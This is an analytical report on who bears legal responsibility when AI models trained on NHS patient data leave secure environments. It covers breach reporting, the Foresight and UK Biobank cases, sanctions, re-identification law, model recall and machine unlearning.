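In the UK, a model can leave a secure data environment before anyone has agreed who will be responsible for it, a gap that DARE UK identified in 2022. The original controller and operator may have no further role once the model is released, and the operator's contract with the researcher may not settle who is responsible for a later breach. A European access body, by contrast, will know whom to pursue if someone breaks the terms of a permit.

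In the readmission example, the model passes from an NHS trust to a university, a software company and a private hospital. Two years later, a security specialist shows that the model reveals which patients were in the training data. The research project has closed, the scientist who built the model has changed jobs, and the trust does not know that the hospital has a copy. Someone has to warn the hospital, inform the regulator and decide whether to withdraw the model.

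### What data protection law asks of each organisation

If the model is anonymous, only contracts can assign these jobs. If it is still personal data, an organisation's legal duties depend on its role. A controller needs a legal ground for using people's data, must tell them what it is doing with it, and must answer their requests to see or erase it. Joint controllers decide together why and how to use the data. They must agree who will carry out each duty, but a patient can exercise her rights against any of them. A processor follows a controller's written instructions.

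Whether an organisation is a controller or a processor depends on what it does, whatever its contract calls it. A company that hosts the model for the trust is normally a processor, but if it starts using the model to develop its own product, it becomes a controller for that use. An organisation can also have different roles for different data. A hospital that sends queries to the hosted model is the controller of its own patients' details, while the trust remains the controller of the model.

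Article 32 of the GDPR requires both controllers and processors to take security measures that match the risk and reflect the state of the art. These include encryption and pseudonymisation, reliable systems, the ability to restore data after a failure, and regular tests of whether the security works.

Regular testing is the hardest of these to arrange for a released model, because the recipient lacks the training records needed to run the worst-case attack. A contract that transfers responsibility for security to the recipient should therefore require the operator to run new tests when the recipient asks.

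A processor that learns of a breach must tell the controller without undue delay. The controller then has 72 hours from learning of the breach to notify the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The controller must also tell the patients if the risk to them is high.

News can travel slowly along a chain of licences. If the hospital, the company and the university each take 48 hours to tell the next organisation, the trust hears after six days. The trust would hear sooner if the hospital's licence required a report to the trust and the company at the same time.

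### Passing on responsibility or keeping it

DARE UK describes two options for a model that may contain personal data. The contract can transfer responsibility to a new controller or processor, or the original controller can keep it.

Making the recipient a controller suits a company that will sell the model and decide how to develop it. The company can fix faults and warn its customers, and it answers directly to the regulator. The trust gives up most of its control, keeping only the rights written into the contract. The company may be less able to help patients, because it has the weights but no list of names. If a woman asks it to erase her data, it may be unable to tell whether she was in the training set. The trust would still have to justify its decision to release the model.

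Keeping the original controller responsible works best for a hosted model. The host acts as a processor, and the trust can tell it to lower the query limit or switch the model off. Patients deal with an organisation they already know. However, the trust needs people who can supervise a model for years. At a workshop run by Hotchkiss and colleagues, data owners felt they lacked the expertise to assess AI projects and relied on the operator to guide them.

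It is hard to treat the recipient as a processor if it holds the model file and uses it for its own purposes. A private hospital that decides alone which patients to score is not following the trust's instructions, so it would not be a processor even if the contract described it as one.

For the readmission model, the company could become the controller of the copies it sells, and the trust could keep a contractual right to withdraw its approval. If the trust and the university continued to improve the model together, they would probably be joint controllers of that work.

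### Dividing up the jobs

The workshops held by Hotchkiss and colleagues concluded that the researcher, data owner, operator and funder should share responsibility for a model's risks. The principle is reasonable, but when four parties share a job, each may assume that another is doing it.

The RELEASE-AI framework, by Crespi-Boixader and colleagues, is more specific. It assigns each of its 28 statements to a role and ranks it as something that role must, should or could do. The statements cover six phases: design, governance, development, evaluation, disclosure control and release. It gives responsibilities to researchers, project teams, output checkers, data controllers and the operator's staff. The related poster, *Practical guide to Artificial Intelligence risks and mitigations for Trusted Research Environments*, extends the duty to help prevent disclosure to the model's owner and the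 product's users, who are the people most likely to have the model when something goes wrong.

DARE UK makes researchers responsible for query controls and for having an outside firm test them, even if another organisation runs the service. It also wants the application for approval to name whoever will run the controls. But the research institution is better placed than a researcher on a three-year contract to take on a duty that may last ten years. The division of responsibilities below builds on DARE UK's recommendations and assigns the jobs they leave open.

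| Task | Controller | Operator | Researcher | Institution | Host | End user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running query controls | Approves the limits | Advises on the limits | Proposes them in the application | Ensures that the host applies them | Runs them and has them tested | Stays within them |
| Watching logs | Can ask to see them | Helps to interpret suspicious queries | Explains what normal use looks like | Checks that the host is watching | Reviews alerts and suspends accounts | Uses a personal login |
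| Reporting a leak | Notifies the regulator and patients | Tells the controller and tests the model | Tells the operator and the institution | Warns everyone it has licensed | Tells the controller and stops the service | Tells the host and the controller |
| Approving a new purpose | Decides | Reassesses the risk and updates the register | Applies for approval | Signs the revised agreement | Blocks the new use until approval | Asks before changing the use |
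| Keeping records | Keeps approvals and contracts | Keeps training data, code and test results | Documents the model | Keeps a list of recipients | Keeps the query logs | Records where it uses the model |

The controller's entry for reporting a leak applies only if the original controller has kept responsibility. If the company has become the controller, it must notify the regulator. An operator that hosts the model has the host's duties as well as its own.

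### What the NHS's standard agreement settles

London SDE's *Data Access Request Form* (2026) includes the terms of the national agreement for organisations that want to use data from NHS regional environments. The user organisation must ensure that its outputs contain no personal data. It has 48 hours to tell the host organisation, which runs the environment, about unauthorised access or anything in the data that might identify a patient. The host notifies the regulator and patients where the law requires it, and responds when patients exercise their rights.

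These terms work less well once a model has left the secure environment. The 48-hour duty concerns the data inside the environment, so if someone discovered a new attack on an exported model, the user organisation could argue that the duty did not apply.

The host's right to audit how the organisation uses the data lasts only for the term of the agreement, and London's form limits access to 12 months. But if the organisation sells a product under the agreement's revenue-sharing terms, the host can inspect the accounts for at least 18 years after the first sale. The host could therefore still be checking what a company earned from a model long after losing the right to audit the company's use of the data.

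The user organisation carries most of the financial risk. It must compensate the host for losses from a breach, including product liability claims over anything it develops. The host's liability for claims about access to the data is generally limited to the fees paid or £50,000, whichever is lower. A university would be wise to check its insurance before licensing a model on these terms. The agreement excludes third-party rights, as do NHS England's service terms.

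### What a data use register should record

A data use register lists the research projects that an operator supports and the datasets they use. Health Data Research UK (HDR UK), a charity that acts as the national institute for health data science, drafted a standard for such registers. The NHS agreement allows but does not require the host to publish a project's details in a register.

DARE UK recommends extending the standard to trained models, so that the public can search for them. The entry would record:

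- what the researchers trained the model to do, and on which datasets;
- when the controller approved its release, and the date and extent of any change to the permitted purpose;
- each release of a newly trained model;
- which organisations are controllers and processors, and how this changes over time;
- the intended and actual uses;
- any regulatory approvals, such as approval as a medical device;
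- the controls that reduce the risk to patients.

It would help to add the date on which approval ends and a contact for anyone who finds a weakness.

A released model's actual uses are the hardest part of the register to keep accurate. DARE UK makes the operator's staff responsible for the register, but unless recipients report back, staff know only the uses the researchers proposed. Each licence should therefore require the recipient to tell the operator about new uses. For a public release, the register can show the model's release date and intended use, but not who has downloaded it.

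DARE UK also suggests making registration compulsory and linking entries to the ICO's register of controllers and to audits of high-risk models. That would help a regulator trace responsibility after a merger, when the organisation named in the original contract might no longer exist.

### When the model becomes a medical device

A model that helps clinicians diagnose or treat patients may legally be a medical device. Its manufacturer is normally the company that puts it on the market under its own name. The manufacturer must show that the device is safe and performs as intended, keep technical documentation, and monitor the device in use. It must also report serious incidents to the regulator and correct or withdraw a faulty product. These duties apply even if the model is anonymous. The operator of a secure data environment does not take them on merely by supplying the training data.

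DARE UK leaves medical device regulation outside its scope, but warns that a manufacturer may need a copy of the training data and code kept available for audit, perhaps for 15 years. The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires documentation to be kept for at least 15 years for implantable devices and at least ten years for other devices, including most software.

The ten-year period begins when the last device goes on the market. If the readmission model counted as a device and the company sold it until the end of 2035, the company would have to keep the documentation until the end of 2045. The Regulation does not explicitly require the documentation to include every training record, so the company should agree with the device's certifier on what an auditor will need to see.

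British requirements may change. In October 2026 the government accepted all 44 recommendations of a national commission on regulating AI in healthcare, according to Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026).

The company cannot store the training records itself because they have to stay inside the secure environment. DARE UK proposes that the operator keep them and the researchers pay. The controller also has to justify keeping the records, since data protection law forbids holding personal data for longer than the purpose requires. A manufacturer's need for an audit trail could justify keeping a locked copy, but not letting other projects use it.

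The standard NHS agreement does not guarantee such a copy. The host can delete data at any time, for example because it can no longer afford to provide them, and then has up to seven days to tell the user organisation. A manufacturer would need a separate agreement on storage before putting a device on sale.

### If the operator closes

An operator may close while it still has records it promised to keep. medConfidential points out that the government's new Health Data Research Service has funding for only five years. DARE UK asks committees to consider, before they approve a project, what would happen if the operator or another essential organisation closed.

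Under the terms published by London SDE, a host that runs short of money for the environment can end the agreement with 30 working days' notice. It can also transfer the agreement to any public or private body that takes over its functions, without asking the user organisation. A transfer keeps the contract in force, but the successor also needs the training data and code, the test results, and the list of people who hold the model. It also needs the records that the first operator withheld from the researchers, because no one can repeat the worst-case attack without them.

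If there is no successor, the controller has to choose between moving the records to another environment and deleting them. The controller remains responsible after the operator closes if the operator was only a processor. Any model the operator hosts will become unavailable, so a hospital that depends on one needs enough notice to find a replacement. The approval could name a fallback host at the start, while there is still money to pay for the move.

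### Foresight, the model that never left

Responsibility can be unclear even while a model remains in one place, as it was with Foresight. This model predicts a patient's next medical event from earlier ones, much as ChatGPT predicts the next word. According to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*, researchers from University College London and King's College London trained it in NHS England's secure data environment on de-identified data from about 57 million people. The journalist Ball (2025) reported in *NHS England pauses AI project fed health data of 57m patients* that they used Llama 2, a language model that Meta had made public.

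The dispute is mainly about who approved the project. medConfidential set out its case in July 2025 in a complaint with questions for the ICO and the National Data Guardian, who advises on patient confidentiality. According to medConfidential's *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), NHS Digital, now part of NHS England, agreed in 2020 to supply data for a research programme on heart disease and Covid-19. The British Heart Foundation Data Science Centre, part of HDR UK, ran the programme and had its own board to approve projects within it.

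medConfidential infers from the Centre's procedures and publicity that HDR UK, not NHS England, approved Foresight. It found no sign in the published minutes that NHS England's data advisory group or the separate panel representing GPs had considered the project. It also complains that NHS England's public register had an entry for the wider programme but did not describe Foresight.

The register listed HDR UK as the applicant but not as a controller, although medConfidential argues that HDR UK made a controller's decisions. If HDR UK did decide why and how to use the records, it was a controller even though the register did not list it as one. However, a board that only chose projects within limits set by the controllers might not be a controller. Whether HDR UK was one depends on what powers NHS England and the universities had given the board, and whether Foresight fell within those powers.

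GPs objected because the training data included records that their practices had supplied for Covid research. Each practice is the controller of the records it holds on its patients, as Ali explains in *Data sovereignty and stewardship* (2026). The joint GP IT committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners said nobody had told it that these data were being used to train an AI model. NHS England then paused the project, according to Digital Health's *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025).

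In a reply published by Digital Health, NHS England said that approved researchers had done the work inside an environment that outsiders could not reach. Results could leave only after a staff member had checked that they could not identify a patient. The researchers had made a similar point when they launched the project. UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* describes a pilot that runs entirely within NHS England's environment. The Data Science Centre's announcement, which medConfidential quotes, says "rigorous approval processes" made the work possible.

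The assurances about security concern whether patients' data could leak, so they do not answer the GPs' objection, which was about permission. Even if a secure environment stops records from leaving, researchers can use them for a purpose that the data controllers never approved.

Citing minutes from June 2025, medConfidential reports that NHS England also ended the Centre's power to approve new projects and sent the pending ones to its own advisory group, which did not support most of them. This suggests that the group applied a stricter standard than the Centre's board, but it is not a finding about Foresight. HDR UK has said publicly that it has responded to medConfidential's concerns. medConfidential replies that it has seen no answer about the projects the group did not support.

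As medConfidential understood it, the model was in a locked folder in NHS England's environment in July 2025. NHS England could therefore stop all work on it with one decision.

NHS England's page still listed the project as paused in July 2026. medConfidential wrote later that year that the team had not submitted the project for approval and that the investigation report did not seem to be public. The ICO has corresponded with NHS England about Foresight, but withheld part of the correspondence when someone requested it (ICO, *IC-421499-H9Y4*, 2025). The ICO does not appear to have published a decision on the complaint.

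## How breaches are found and what follows

Foresight was easy to halt because it had never left NHS England's environment. Once a model has left, someone has to discover misuse before anyone can act on it. The best evidence of how misuse is discovered comes from breaches involving data, because there are no well-documented cases involving released models.

### How UK Biobank learned of its breach

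On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher, presumably in China, emailed UK Biobank to report that someone was selling its participants' records on Xianyu, a consumer marketplace owned by Alibaba. Staff searched the site and found more than 160 listings that mentioned UK Biobank. Most offered either help with analysis or statistics that were already public, but three appeared to offer participants' records. One advertised data on all 500,000 participants. UK Biobank believes that nobody bought any.

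UK Biobank was already searching for exposed data and paying an outside firm to monitor the internet and the dark web, but this monitoring missed every listing (UK Biobank, 2026). Its report does not give dates for the exports, so outsiders cannot tell how long the data had been in circulation.

Once staff had seen a sample, or even a screenshot, they could use its coded identifiers to quickly trace which approved project had received the data. Lead researchers at two hospitals then said that someone outside the project had used a registered colleague's login. UK Biobank could not verify these explanations. The third listing is still unexplained, because its screenshot matched a project in Beijing while the data matched one in Shanghai.

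A stolen model would be harder to trace. Its weights usually contain no patient identifiers, so the operator would need a watermark to tell whose copy had leaked.

### What each method of detection can see

**Whistleblowers** can report misuse that leaves no trace in a log, such as a colleague running a model on a private laptop, but this depends on luck and on the informant knowing whom to tell. A second anonymous informant wrote to UK Biobank on 25 April about MUMDATA, a Chinese company that teaches data analysis. UK Biobank traced a screenshot in the company's training materials to a project at Soochow University.

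**Searches of public code sites** find data that researchers have carelessly published. Journals often require scientists to publish their code, and some scientists have uploaded participants' data with it. UK Biobank first found such a case in 2022, according to its chief executive, Collins (2026). It now searches these sites daily and makes researchers check their code with a special tool before publishing. The Next Web reports that UK Biobank sent GitHub 80 legal notices between July and December 2025. Rocher and Morley report in *UK health data research infrastructure must take privacy risk seriously* that one exposed file held hospital diagnoses and dates for more than 400,000 people.

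A search for participants' records would probably miss a file of model weights that had memorised them. An operator could search for the file's checksum instead, but fine-tuning the model or converting the file would change the checksum.

**Recipients' own reports** depend on the recipient noticing a breach and admitting it. UK Biobank requires every institution to declare each year that it is complying with its contract, and suspends those that do not make the declaration. A hospital that does not know about a shared login can sign it in good faith. Institutions also tell regulators about only some of the breaches they find. NHS trusts have investigated 2,914 breaches of patient data since 2021 and referred 409 of them to the ICO, according to International Business Times UK's *NHS Data Breach Crisis Revealed as Only 400 of Almost 3,000 Cases* (2026). These figures cover patient data in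 general, and the law does not require trusts to report breaches that are unlikely to put anyone at risk.

**Audits** can find breaches that nobody has reported. NHS England can audit a researcher's use of its environment at any time without notice. Auditing an outside party requires a contractual right, and the auditor sees only the computers and records that the party discloses. Audits also cover only a sample. About 700 institutions have not confirmed that they deleted UK Biobank data after their contracts ended. If 35 of them still used the data, an auditor who visited 20 institutions at random would find one offender on average, but would find none about a third of the time. UK Biobank's Oversight Committee therefore recommends choosing whom to audit according to risk.

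| Method | Public release | Transfer between environments | Release to an outside party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower | May reveal private misuse by a user nobody knew about | May reveal shared logins or attacks inside the environment | May reveal copies and uses hidden from an auditor |
| Search of public sites | Finds copies, but most will be lawful | Any copy found is evidence of a breach | Finds leaked copies, but not private misuse |
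| Recipient's report | Unlikely, as most users are unknown | The receiving operator can report misuse and attempted exports | Depends on the recipient's honesty and record-keeping |
| Audit | Can examine the publisher, but not the users | Can compare logs and files with the approval | Can examine what the recipient discloses, if the contract allows it |

Query logs help as well, but only where someone other than the suspect keeps them.

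### Suspending a person or an institution

An operator can impose a sanction within minutes, without going to court. NHS England can suspend a researcher's access for any reason, including suspected misuse. In North East and North Cumbria, Ball's policy allows suspension for attempts to get round the output check as well as for successful breaches. It requires researchers to put even a single number that they could have memorised through that check.

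UK Biobank first suspended the individuals involved and three institutions, as Collins told participants in April. By June it had banned four Chinese hospitals. Two of them, the Beijing hospital in the unexplained case and its collaborator, may regain access when the investigation ends. Banning a whole hospital punishes researchers who did nothing wrong, but it gives every institution a reason to stop staff from sharing logins.

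Researchers with no connection to the breach were affected most. At the government's request, UK Biobank closed its platform to all researchers, and many missed or risked missing deadlines for theses and funded projects. UK Biobank told them to expect access again in early May. In November it was still waiting for approval from the government and the bodies that control national health data, according to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026). A University of Manchester meeting planned for 16 December is to cover the staged reopening (*UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting*, 2026).

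The penalties for leaks on code sites have been milder. Collins describes removal of the data, reminders, compulsory training and a warning that careless institutions will lose access, but he does not mention anyone who has lost it.

Suspension would work well against someone who misused a model in a second secure environment or through a hosted service, because it would end their use of the model. It has less effect on anyone who already holds the weights, especially a software company that needs nothing more from the operator. A university that depends on the operator for its next project would still lose a lot.

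### Damages and injunctions

A data controller can sue a recipient that breaks a contract with the controller, or a contract with someone else that gives the controller enforceable rights. Damages normally compensate the controller for its own loss. In the readmission example, the private hospital uses the model to turn away expensive patients. Those patients suffer most of the harm, while the NHS trust may have lost only what it spent on its investigation.

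The contract can deal with this by fixing in advance the sum payable for a breach. English courts will enforce such a clause unless the sum is out of all proportion to the interest the clause protects. A court may also award the fee the controller could reasonably have charged for permission. In *Morris-Garner v One Step* (2018), the UK Supreme Court limited this measure to cases where the breach deprives the claimant of a valuable asset, and gave confidentiality agreements as an example. A trust could argue that its control over the model is such an asset.

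An injunction is often more useful, because it orders the hospital to stop. A judge can grant a temporary one within days if the trust shows that waiting for a trial would cause harm that money could not repair. Someone who disobeys the order can go to prison for contempt of court. But the trust has to know whom to name, and a court in London has little power over an anonymous downloader or a seller abroad.

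Patients can claim compensation under data protection law for financial loss or distress, but group claims are difficult. In *Lloyd v Google* (2021), the Supreme Court refused to let one man claim on behalf of millions of iPhone users without showing what each had suffered. In *Prismall v Google* (2024), the Court of Appeal stopped a similar claim for about 1.6 million people whose hospital records the Royal Free London NHS trust had passed to Google's AI company DeepMind. A large group of patients whose data a model exposed would face the same obstacle.

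### What the regulator can do

The ICO can demand information, inspect an organisation, order it to erase or stop using personal data, and fine it up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. These powers apply to a released model only if the model is personal data for someone who holds it.

The ICO could act against the private hospital even if the model were anonymous, because the hospital enters its own patients' details to get each score. If the hospital uses those details unfairly or without a legal ground, the ICO can order it to stop. The order would not depend on any contract, so it could succeed even if a broken chain of licences had left the trust with no claim.

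In practice, the regulator often chooses a milder measure, and its decision can take years. Muncaster (2026) reports in *ICO Reprimands Criminal Records Office After 2023 Breach* that failures in software updates and security monitoring led to the 2023 breach. The ICO issued the reprimand, a formal criticism without a fine, in August 2026. UK Biobank told the ICO about the Xianyu listings within 72 hours of the first email, and no penalty against UK Biobank appears to be public.

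### The criminal offences

Section 170 of the Data Protection Act 2018 makes it an offence to knowingly or recklessly obtain, disclose or keep personal data without the controller's consent. Selling or offering to sell such data is also an offence. On 29 April the ICO's criminal investigators contacted UK Biobank to find out whether a third party had broken this section. They were not investigating UK Biobank itself. No result appears to be public.

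The maximum sentence under section 170 is a fine, and some cases never reach court. *ICO Cautions Healthcare Worker After Princess of Wales Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) describes a hospital insider who received a caution after trying to sell a royal's medical records.

Under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, anyone who knowingly gains unauthorised access to data on a computer, for example by using a colleague's login, can receive up to two years in prison. The Act can apply to someone in China who accesses UK Biobank's platform without authorisation, because the platform runs on British servers. But the UK has no extradition treaty with mainland China, so a trial would be unlikely. The Act is less suited than section 170 to an approved researcher who logs in properly and then takes data out, because the researcher had permission to see the data.

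The Digital Economy Act 2017 lets public authorities share information, such as tax or education records, for accredited research. Someone who discloses, without authority, personal information received under these powers can face up to two years in prison. The offence covers information that identifies a person, alone or in combination with other information, so it might cover a model that exposed identifiable taxpayers. The research powers exclude bodies that only provide health services or adult social care, so the offence would not normally protect records supplied by an NHS trust.

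### Whether attacking a model counts as re-identification

Section 171 of the Data Protection Act makes it an offence to re-identify de-identified personal data knowingly or recklessly without the consent of the controller who de-identified them. Data are de-identified under this section if nobody can attribute them to a specific person "without more", meaning without further information. Using the re-identified data afterwards is a separate offence. The maximum penalty is again a fine.

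Parliament wrote the section with datasets in mind, and no reported judgment appears to apply it to a trained model. The answer probably depends on the attack:

- **Extracting a record and naming the patient.** An attacker opens a support vector machine, finds a coded row and works out whose it is. This fits the offence well. Copying the row without linking it to anyone probably does not, because the data remain de-identified.
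- **Extracting a name.** A language model trained on clinical notes repeats a patient's name that the researchers failed to remove. The attacker has not re-identified anything, because that part of the data was never de-identified. Section 170 may apply instead.
- **Membership inference.** An attacker enters a politician's details and concludes that he was in a cancer study. A prosecutor could argue that the attacker has attributed hidden information in the weights to a named man. The defence could reply that the attacker began with his name, recovered no record and obtained only a probability.

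The defence has the better argument on membership inference, because the section applies only if someone turns de-identified information into identified information. The defence might also argue that the model was anonymous and contained no personal data to re-identify, although a successful attack would be evidence against that.

The Act gives people who re-identify data a defence if they reasonably believed that the individual concerned had consented. That would help a journalist who repeated the Guardian's test, in which reporters found a UK Biobank volunteer's record using facts she had supplied about herself. The Act also provides a defence for re-identification that is justified in the public interest.

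Section 172 sets conditions for a further defence, which covers people who test how well data have been de-identified. The tester must:

1. act in order to test the de-identification;
2. not intend to cause or threaten damage or distress to anyone;
3. reasonably believe that the re-identification is justified in the public interest;
4. tell the ICO or the responsible controller without undue delay, and within 72 hours of becoming aware of it where feasible.

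This defence matters for an independent security specialist who finds a weakness in a public model. An operator's staff do not need it when they attack a model with the controller's consent. But the defence applies only to re-identification under section 171, so the specialist could still breach a licence that forbids attacks. A licence should therefore allow testing on the same four conditions.

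### Recalling a model

Punishing a recipient does not remove the model from the recipient's computers. DARE UK wants controllers to be able to recall a risky model, but recipients must comply only if a contract or court order requires it.

To recall the readmission model, the trust would tell the university to stop using it, the university would tell the company, and the company would tell each hospital. Each would then delete the file, its backups and any versions made from it, and return a certificate. The trust can't check a certificate that says only that the model was deleted, so a useful one would also give the checksum of the deleted file, the computers that held it and the name of everyone who had received a copy.

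An institution may certify that it has deleted data without knowing that an employee kept a copy. UK Biobank has struggled to get any certificate from the 700 institutions that have not replied, though some of them may have deleted the data. NHS England's user agreement requires researchers who leave to remove any copies of third-party software that NHS England provided, and to certify this within 30 days if asked. That clause does not mention models or other results that the researchers have taken out.

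A recall clause should explicitly cover fine-tuned versions of the model and imitations trained on its answers. Fine-tuned versions are easy to miss because their file names and checksums differ from the original's. The clause should also give hospitals time to find a replacement for a clinical tool.

### What machine unlearning can and cannot do

Deleting the whole model may seem excessive if only a few patients' records cause the problem. Machine unlearning aims to remove the influence of those records and keep the rest of what the model has learned.

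The reliable way to remove records from a trained model is to retrain it without them. This can take a lot of computation, so Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a method that takes less in *Machine Unlearning* (2021). For example, researchers could divide 10,000 patients into 20 groups of 500, train a separate model on each group and combine the models' answers. If one patient withdraws, they retrain only her group's model, which takes roughly a twentieth of the work.

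The saving shrinks as more people leave. If k patients withdraw at random, the expected number of groups to retrain is about

20 × (1 − (19/20)^k).

Withdrawals by 20 patients would affect about 13 of the 20 groups. UK Biobank had confirmed 158 withdrawals by 22 May 2026, and that many would almost certainly affect all 20 groups. Training on small groups can also make the model less accurate, and researchers have to choose this design before they start.

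Approximate methods adjust the finished weights instead, for example by training the model to do worse on the unwanted records. They are faster but may only hide the information. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025), Zhang and colleagues found that language models kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget. Compressing the weights to lower precision, which people routinely do to save memory, raised the figure to 83%.

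Even perfect unlearning changes only the retrained copy. An attacker who kept the old version can still attack it and compare it with the new one. Chen and colleagues showed in *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (2021) that differences between the two versions can reveal whose record the developers removed. A patient who asks for their record to be removed from a public model could therefore end up more exposed than before.

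Removing the most vulnerable patients' records from the training data may not make the others safe. In *The Privacy Onion Effect* (2022), Carlini and colleagues deleted the records most exposed to attack and retrained the model, and some records that had been safe became vulnerable. Staff therefore need to repeat the full attack test on the retrained model.

Unlearning works best for a hosted model, because the host can replace the only copy. If several hospitals hold the model, unlearning also requires recalling the old version. After a public release, unlearning protects patients only against people who had not already downloaded the old version.

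### American orders to delete models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has ordered several companies to delete models as well as the data used to build them. The aim is to stop companies from continuing to benefit from data they obtained or used improperly.

| Company and year | What the company did | What the FTC required |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica, 2019 | Used deception to collect Facebook users' data for political profiling | Delete the data and any algorithms or equations derived from them |
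| Everalbum, 2021 | Misled users of a photo app about face recognition and kept photos after they closed their accounts | Delete those photos, face data taken without consent, and models developed with users' photos |
| WW International and Kurbo, 2022 | Collected children's data through a weight-loss app without proper parental consent | Delete the data and any algorithms derived from them, and pay $1.5 million |
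| Ring, 2023 | Let staff view customers' private videos and used videos to train algorithms without consent | Delete models and other products derived from videos it had unlawfully reviewed, and pay $5.8 million |
| Rite Aid, 2023 | Used face recognition in its shops without reasonable safeguards, which led staff to accuse innocent customers | Delete the images and any models built from them, tell third parties to do the same, and stop using such systems for five years |

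These orders show that a regulator can treat a model as a product of wrongdoing without proving that anyone could extract personal data from it. This approach would help a British trust avoid arguing over whether the weights are personal data. The EDPB has also said that European regulators may order the deletion of an unlawfully developed model if this is proportionate.

Each of the five orders was directed at a company that had built or used the models itself, and none concerned approved medical researchers. Of the orders in the table, only Rite Aid's explicitly extends to copies held by others, and the company's duty there is to tell the holders to delete them. The FTC also has limited authority over non-profit organisations, which include many American universities and hospitals.

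### Whether contract terms deter anyone

There appears to be no public record of a sanction for misusing a model released from a secure data environment. medConfidential complains that HDR UK has faced no consequences over Foresight, but that model never left its secure environment, and no regulator has published a finding that HDR UK broke the rules. The lack of cases could mean that recipients behave well, that few models have been released or that misuse has gone unnoticed.

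The UK Biobank case gives critics good reason to think that contracts are not enforced. The Next Web points out that the breach came to light only because the sellers advertised in public. If they had approached a buyer privately, UK Biobank's monitoring would have found nothing. Hundreds of institutions missed their deadline for confirming deletion and, until the committee's report, faced no published penalty. The problem is older than UK Biobank's platform. Esther Oxford reported in the BMJ investigation *Hundreds of patient data breaches are left unpunished* (2022) that organisations had continued to receive NHS data after audits found that they had broken their agreements.

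The same case shows that contracts have some effect. The hospitals answered UK Biobank's letters and identified how the data had got out, and at least one confirmed that it had deleted older downloads. They had a reason to cooperate because their researchers wanted to keep access. The people who exported the data had much less to lose. In the two incidents that were explained, they were a postgraduate and a temporary employee who were not registered on the projects.

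A rational recipient compares the gain from a breach with the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught. If a ban would cost a university £5 million in research, a 2% chance of detection gives an expected cost of £100,000. For a temporary employee who risks a £5,000 fine, the expected cost at the same chance is £100. Contract terms are therefore likely to deter established institutions, and to influence individuals mainly by making those institutions supervise them.

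Breaches are easier to deter when the operator releases models to recipients who depend on it for future access, have personal logins and face a real prospect of an audit. Raising the chance of detection from 2% to 10% would deter as much as making the penalty five times larger, and a controller can improve detection without waiting for Parliament or a court.
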